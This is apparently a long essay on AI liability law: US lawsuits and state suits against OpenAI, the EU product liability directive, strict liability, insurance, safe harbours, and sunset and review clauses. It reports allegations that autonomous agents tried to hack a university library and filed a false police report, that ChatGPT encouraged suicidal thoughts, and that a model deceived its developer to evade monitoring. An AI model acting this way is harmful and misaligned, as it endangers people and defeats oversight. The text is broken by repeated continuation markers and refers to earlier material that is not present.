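The ruling has less authority than its fame suggests. As The Dispatch points out, a judge at that stage of a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties settled in January 2026, before anyone had tested those allegations at trial. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as unresolved. The order is more definite than that, but one trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

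### The private suits against OpenAI

Many of the private suits are now in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. Four more plaintiffs sued in October, including one whose case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect these cases to join the others, Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

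Some of the other plaintiffs are suing over what a ChatGPT user did to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns her death, and a federal case concerns his. In April a judge refused to pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Three suits in Florida concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In one of the suits, it also argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

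Bystanders gained rights against carmakers decades after buyers did, but both groups are suing over AI within four years of ChatGPT's release.

One of the plaintiffs' theories, negligent entrustment, comes almost directly from car law. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for an anonymous woman, lists it first, ahead of negligence and strict product liability. Rosa Lewis's lawyers made a similar argument in *Lewis v. Amorous* when they said it was careless to let an inexperienced youth drive. But a car's owner knew who was borrowing it, whereas OpenAI lets almost anyone sign up, so the theory will probably work only where the company had some reason to worry about a particular user.

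In an October suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy instead compare ChatGPT to a doctor. They say it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors are generally liable only if they fail to meet a standard of professional care, so this comparison could help a plaintiff show carelessness but would not lead to strict liability.

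### What the states want

Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot maker when it sued Character Technologies early in 2026. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The case moved to federal court in July. A judge sent it back to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 28 September, the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

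On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and that some also want limits on self-improving models. Texas filed a similar suit on 23 October.

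OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No state suit against OpenAI appears to have produced a ruling on liability yet.

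Even if the eight states win, we may learn little from the decisions about who pays for an injury, because a company can break a consumer protection law without injuring anyone. Florida's product liability and negligence claims are more relevant. The suits could also end in settlements that become a standard. In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Meta had reason to do so, since its rivals could otherwise avoid the cost of those measures.

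Harm by autonomous agents has reached the courts too. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. The complaint asks for court orders rather than compensation, so a library that paid to repair its systems would still have to bring its own case to recover the money.

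### Europe's answer

European governments have dealt with the question mostly through legislation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have kept the fault rule but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

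The EU did revise its general directive on defective products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new version explicitly covers software, including AI systems, so European courts will not have to repeat the argument in Garcia's case. Victims still have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely, the court can presume it. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which will matter for claims about chatbots.

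It has some large exceptions. Free and open-source software is exempt unless the developer supplies it commercially. A developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. AI models often surprise the people who build them, so this defence could excuse developers from liability for many defects.

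The directive may outlast every American ruling so far. It prevents member states from adopting stricter or looser rules on the points it covers, so no country can easily try its own approach the way Florida did with car owners. The 1985 directive it replaced lasted almost forty years, and Japan and Australia modelled laws on it.

### Strict liability for severe harm

The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under a fault rule, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution, release a dangerous model anyway and owe nothing. Weil proposes that courts treat training and releasing such models as abnormally dangerous,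 a category that already carries strict liability for activities such as blasting with explosives.

Strict liability alone would not be enough for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million of it. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a larger one could have happened. If the same release also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1 million accident, the extra award would have to be $990 million to cover the remaining $99 million of expected harm.

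Such an award would be hard to defend in court. The jury would have to guess the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the victim's loss, and here they would be 990 times. A legislature could instead charge developers a fee for the risk, but it would have to guess the same probability. A rough estimate may still be better than ignoring the risk.

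Another problem is that judges usually refuse to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common. This helped keep cars out of the category, and it could do the same for chatbots, which millions of people already use. Weil's side can reasonably answer that very few companies train frontier models, however many people use them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports its author's earlier argument that liability for certain catastrophic accidents should be strict, limited and exclusive. The developer alone would pay, up to a cap, without proof of fault. The usual model is nuclear power. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but victims of a disaster that exceeds it would need help from the government or go unpaid.

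### Compulsory insurance

A rule that makes developers pay is of little use if they have no money, as crash victims found in the 1920s. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers could charge careless companies more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but not catastrophes. That cover could shrink, because in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

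*Acting with AI* (2026) objects that insurance determines who pays but not who was responsible. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care unless its liability depends on the precautions it took. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their customers and setting premiums accordingly, but that works best when they have many claims to learn from. Car insurers could learn from thousands of crashes a year, while an insurer of frontier AI developers would have only a few customers and might have no past catastrophes to study.

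A legislature would also have to set a minimum amount of cover. It could make that minimum rise with inflation from the start, which California did not do for car insurance.

A more radical option is to pay victims from a public fund without asking who was at fault, as New Zealand does for accidents generally. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites a 2019 proposal of this kind for AI injuries. Victims would get paid sooner, but developers would have less reason to prevent harm unless they financed the fund according to the risk they create.

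### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if the company meets a set standard. The RISE Act, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, as long as the developers publish certain technical information. California's SB 813, in its original form, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a private body had certified their models. The California bill stalled in committee in 2025.

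Supporters say that developers need to know what the law requires of them, and that protection from lawsuits gives them a reason to meet a standard they could otherwise ignore. The main objection is that the standard may be too low. Publishing information about a model does not make it safe, and victims could go uncompensated if the developer had complied. A weaker form of protection would let a court presume that a compliant developer had been careful, but allow the victim to prove otherwise.

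In 1966 Congress rejected a safe harbour for carmakers by stating in the safety act that meeting a federal standard did not exempt them from injury suits. The Supreme Court nevertheless gave them a partial one in 2000, when it blocked a suit over a 1987 Honda without an airbag because the federal standard had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices.

A safe harbour would probably be the hardest of these proposals to repeal, because it would save developers money every year and earn money for the bodies that certified them.

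### Which rulings other courts may copy

The distinction between an app's design and its ideas is the part of Garcia's case most likely to spread, because it lets judges allow a claim to proceed without deciding whether chatbots have free speech. The distinction was partly borrowed from earlier litigation over social media, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Lawyers' summaries may make it sound more settled than it is, much as Huddy's book did for cars. Morrison Foerster, for example, wrote in a headline that software has gained "new status as a product", which is a broad conclusion to draw from an early order in a case that settled.

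California's courts will probably matter more in the end, because they have so many of the cases. A trial ruling there has no value as precedent, as McLaughlin (2023) noted in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a case about whether the Uber app was a product. A decision on ChatGPT by a California appeal court would bind trial judges across the state, and judges elsewhere would read it closely.

The eight October complaints are largely copies of one another because the states share the same lawyers. The states' courts will therefore start from the same description of the problem, even if they rule differently.

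Plaintiffs now plead negligence, strict product liability and sometimes negligent entrustment in the same complaint, which suggests that nobody knows which theory will win. Signs that a default is forming would include lawyers dropping the theories that lose, judges citing earlier cases on whether AI is a product instead of arguing the question through, and standard insurance policies putting AI injuries in one fixed category. Agreement among appeal courts in several states would be stronger evidence. If those courts disagree for years, the question will stay open.

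Settlements could hide much of how people are compensated for harm caused by AI. If AI companies settle every serious claim, they could set the usual payout for an injury, much as car insurers did, and do so mostly in private.

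## How can early rules be kept open to change?

Judges can refine a liability rule whenever a new case arrives, but a statute normally stays the same until a legislature votes to change it, so inaction preserves whatever the first legislators chose. Legislators can weaken this default in advance, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | If nobody acts | In AI law |
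|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Not in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act |
| Scheduled review | The rule stays | SB 53 and the AI Act |
| Threshold an agency can adjust | The old figure stays | The AI Act, and SB 1047 (vetoed) |
| Sum indexed to inflation | The sum changes anyway | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
| Time-limited trial | The old rule returns | The AI Act's supervised testing schemes |
| Incident reporting | The rule stays, but evidence builds up | The AI Act and the three state laws |

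### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. According to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), English parliaments were using such clauses by 1500. *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025) suggests them for AI rules, so that legislators would have to justify each rule again after a few years.

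Britain's Motor Car Act 1903 is a discouraging example of a temporary law. Parliament kept renewing it through the Expiring Laws Continuance Acts, each of which extended a whole list of such laws, so nobody had to make a separate case for keeping the 20 mph limit.

Molloy and colleagues describe similar problems with modern laws on terrorism and COVID-19. Renewal debates can be short and poorly attended, and legislators may lack good information about how the law has worked. A sunset clause can also weaken scrutiny of the original bill, because legislators expect to examine it properly later.

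Sunset clauses also seem to help bills pass, according to earlier research on the US Congress cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). In other experiments, people were more willing to approve a restriction on rights if it was a temporary compromise, and more willing to extend one that had already been in force. Passing a law with an end date may therefore be an easy way to make it permanent.

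But most of the temporary laws in a study of the Israeli parliament did expire, according to *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017). Temporary laws also rose from 3.49 percent of all laws in the first parliament to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. However, the findings cast doubt on the idea that legislators use temporary laws to experiment or to improve regulation. Some of the expired laws may have dealt with short-lived problems and lapsed without anyone needing to reconsider them.

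Many American states use sunset clauses to review agencies and licensing boards, typically every four to twelve years. Legislative staff or state auditors usually examine the agency and recommend ending it, changing it or leaving it alone (Baugus and Bose 2015, *Sunset Legislation in the States*). A study of the states from 1963 to 2022 found that sunsets on agencies brought the most consistent gains. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Quandt, who co-wrote that study, says that sunsets on individual rules help only if legislators genuinely review them and the rule lapses unless they vote to keep it.

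The Cicero Institute's *New Research* calls this study the most rigorous test so far, but Quandt is the institute's chief economist. The gains are economic, so they don't show whether the lapsed rules had been protecting anyone.

### Scheduled reviews

A review clause requires someone to study a law at set times, but the law stays in force whatever they find. California will first review SB 53 by 1 January 2027, and then every year. The state's Department of Technology "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions that determine which companies and models the law covers, according to AGORA's text of the Act, but the legislature is free to ignore those recommendations.

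An earlier version of the bill went further by letting the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The analysis lists the removal of this power among several changes intended to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in the same set of amendments, so they narrowed the law while making it harder to widen again.

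*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to check the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to carry out a broader evaluation by August 2028 and every four years after that.

For the first yearly check, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials sorted through 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 percent deserved a closer look. Most member states that responded thought it was too early to change either list, because the rules had barely begun to apply.

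The Commission still found one possible gap: AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. It could add a high-risk use to the Act on its own, but a new ban would need legislation, so it could only report the gap to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The review was more than a formality, but the newest incidents it covered were a year old when the report came out in May 2026.

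Two months later the EU amended the Act through ordinary legislation, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Governments that badly want a change do not need a review clause. A review is probably most useful for problems that grow slowly and that no powerful group complains about, like California's outdated insurance minimum.

### Thresholds an agency can adjust

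A legislature can also let an agency change a number without a new law. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under powers that a law gives it.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a duty to update the figure. But the Commission decides when an update is necessary, and on 27 July 2026 the figure was still 10^25, although more than 30 models had passed it a year earlier. Leaving it unchanged may be right, since a higher threshold would release some models from the extra duties, but it shows that the power to change a number may go unused.

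Under Article 97, the Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. This is close to a sunset clause, except that the power continues by default.

SB 1047 would have required more frequent changes. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a California agency "shall issue regulations to update both of the following thresholds" every year from 2027. One threshold was for training a new model and the other for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

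Regular updates make it harder for companies to design their products around a rule. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies learn to build for the legal category instead of for safety, and that governments should treat rules as hypotheses to test and revise. A developer has less reason to stop just short of a threshold of 10^26 operations if the threshold may change the following year. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often companies design around rules.

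### Sums indexed to inflation

SB 1047's other threshold, a training cost of $100 million, would have been "adjusted annually for inflation" from 2026, using California's consumer price index. The agency could not have changed it. Indexing needs no vote and no decision by an official. It would have worked well for California's insurance minimum.

Adjusting the $100 million threshold for inflation would have made the problem worse for AI training, because consumer prices usually rise while computing gets cheaper. If inflation ran at 3 percent a year, four adjustments would have raised the threshold to about $113 million in 2029. By then, on the projection used earlier, 10^26 operations would cost only $31 million. A developer could have used about 3.6 × 10^26 operations without coming under the law, compared with 3.2 × 10^26 if the threshold had stayed at $100 million.

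If legislators had tied the sum to the price of computing instead, it would have fallen to $20 million by 2029, and any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have cost enough to be covered. The choice of index therefore matters as much as the decision to have one. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold has no index. Consumer prices would suit it reasonably well, because the threshold is meant to spare smaller companies.

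### Trials and incident data

In a time-limited trial, a government adopts a rule for a fixed period or in a few places and decides beforehand what it will measure. The trial has to last long enough for people to adjust. Los Angeles's parking ban, which lasted 17 days, was too short for that.

Comparing states is a worse way to test AI rules than it mostly was for car rules, because the same few companies operate in different states with the same models. Illinois, for example, will require audits from 2028 and California will not. If an audit leads a company to improve its safety practices, Californians will benefit too, so comparing the two states would not show the audit's effect. Researchers would have to compare the companies before and after the audits began, when much else about AI will also have changed.

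The AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The European Commission expects the sandboxes to help reveal gaps in the rules. But companies choose whether to take part, and those that worry regulators most may stay out, so regulators would learn less about them.

Incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. From January 2027, the law requires the state's emergency services office to produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

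SB 53's definition of an incident will limit what the summaries can show. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. SB 53 covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe by doing so. But if disasters are rare, California officials will have to learn mostly from near misses, and they will not hear about many of them.

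The reports also need enough detail. The Commission relied on brief summaries in a public database and could not classify some incidents because it lacked information.

### The case against flexible rules

Companies need to know which rules will apply to them. A developer reserves computing power well before it trains a large model, and a regulatory threshold that changes in the meantime could disrupt its plans. A company that expects a law to expire in three years also has less reason to spend money complying with it.

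Governments can meet much of this objection by making changes on a fixed date, with notice, and only for models whose training starts later. Australia does something similar with regulations, many of which expire automatically after ten years. The Attorney-General must give parliament a list of those due to expire about 18 months in advance, according to *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*. California's reviewers must also consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them.

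A harder objection is that companies may gain influence over whoever can change the rule. An agency that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too. To prevent this, SB 1047 required a nine-member board to approve the agency's regulations and barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. But the bill also reserved one seat for someone from the AI industry and let the officials who appointed members remove them at will. A simpler safeguard would let the agency tighten a rule but require a legislative vote to loosen it.

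Keeping the decision with the legislature does not remove the problem, because companies lobby legislators too. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes sunset reviews as a way for legislatures to check agencies that special interests influence. But if Callander is right that an industry's political power grows with its size, a growing industry will be more powerful at each renewal vote. Companies that dislike a safety rule only have to block its renewal under a sunset clause, whereas under a review clause they have to win a vote to repeal it. This is a good reason to prefer review clauses for rules that restrain a growing industry.

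In a law review article on temporary legislation, Gersen argues that temporary laws have a "political dark side" but should be the normal choice in certain well-defined areas of policy. The article examines laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Some rules are valuable because they are hard to undo. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers from AI. An engineer deciding whether to speak up needs to know that the protection will still exist if her employer retaliates a few years later. Regular reviews would not help her, and she might keep quiet if the protection were about to expire. This objection to keeping rules open to change seems right, but only for some rules.

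### Which rules to keep open

It is reasonable to make a rule easy to revise if it depends on facts about the technology that are likely to change, and if officials can correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. A rule should be hard to revise if people take risks because they rely on it, or if even a short lapse could cause irreversible harm.

Compute thresholds, cost limits and the choice of safety tests belong in the first group. Whistleblower protection, an injured person's right to sue and the duty to report serious incidents belong in the second, though the form of the reports can still change.

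Illinois's audit requirement rests on a principle worth keeping, that someone independent should check a developer, but nobody knows yet what auditors should examine or who should choose them. A review of those questions in 2030 could draw on two years of audits, and audit firms would have less to lose from a change then than in 2040.

A sunset clause suits federal pre-emption better than it suits most safety rules. If a ban on state AI laws expired, the states could experiment again. Developers who wanted to keep the ban would have to persuade Congress to renew it, and Congress could ask for stronger national rules in return.

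Any pause on state AI rules would have to be short. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on many of them, and Frazier reports that critics complained it could leave a regulatory vacuum for ten years because Congress had been passing so few laws. Three or four years would be long enough to write a national law, but would give companies less time to organise their business around having no state laws.
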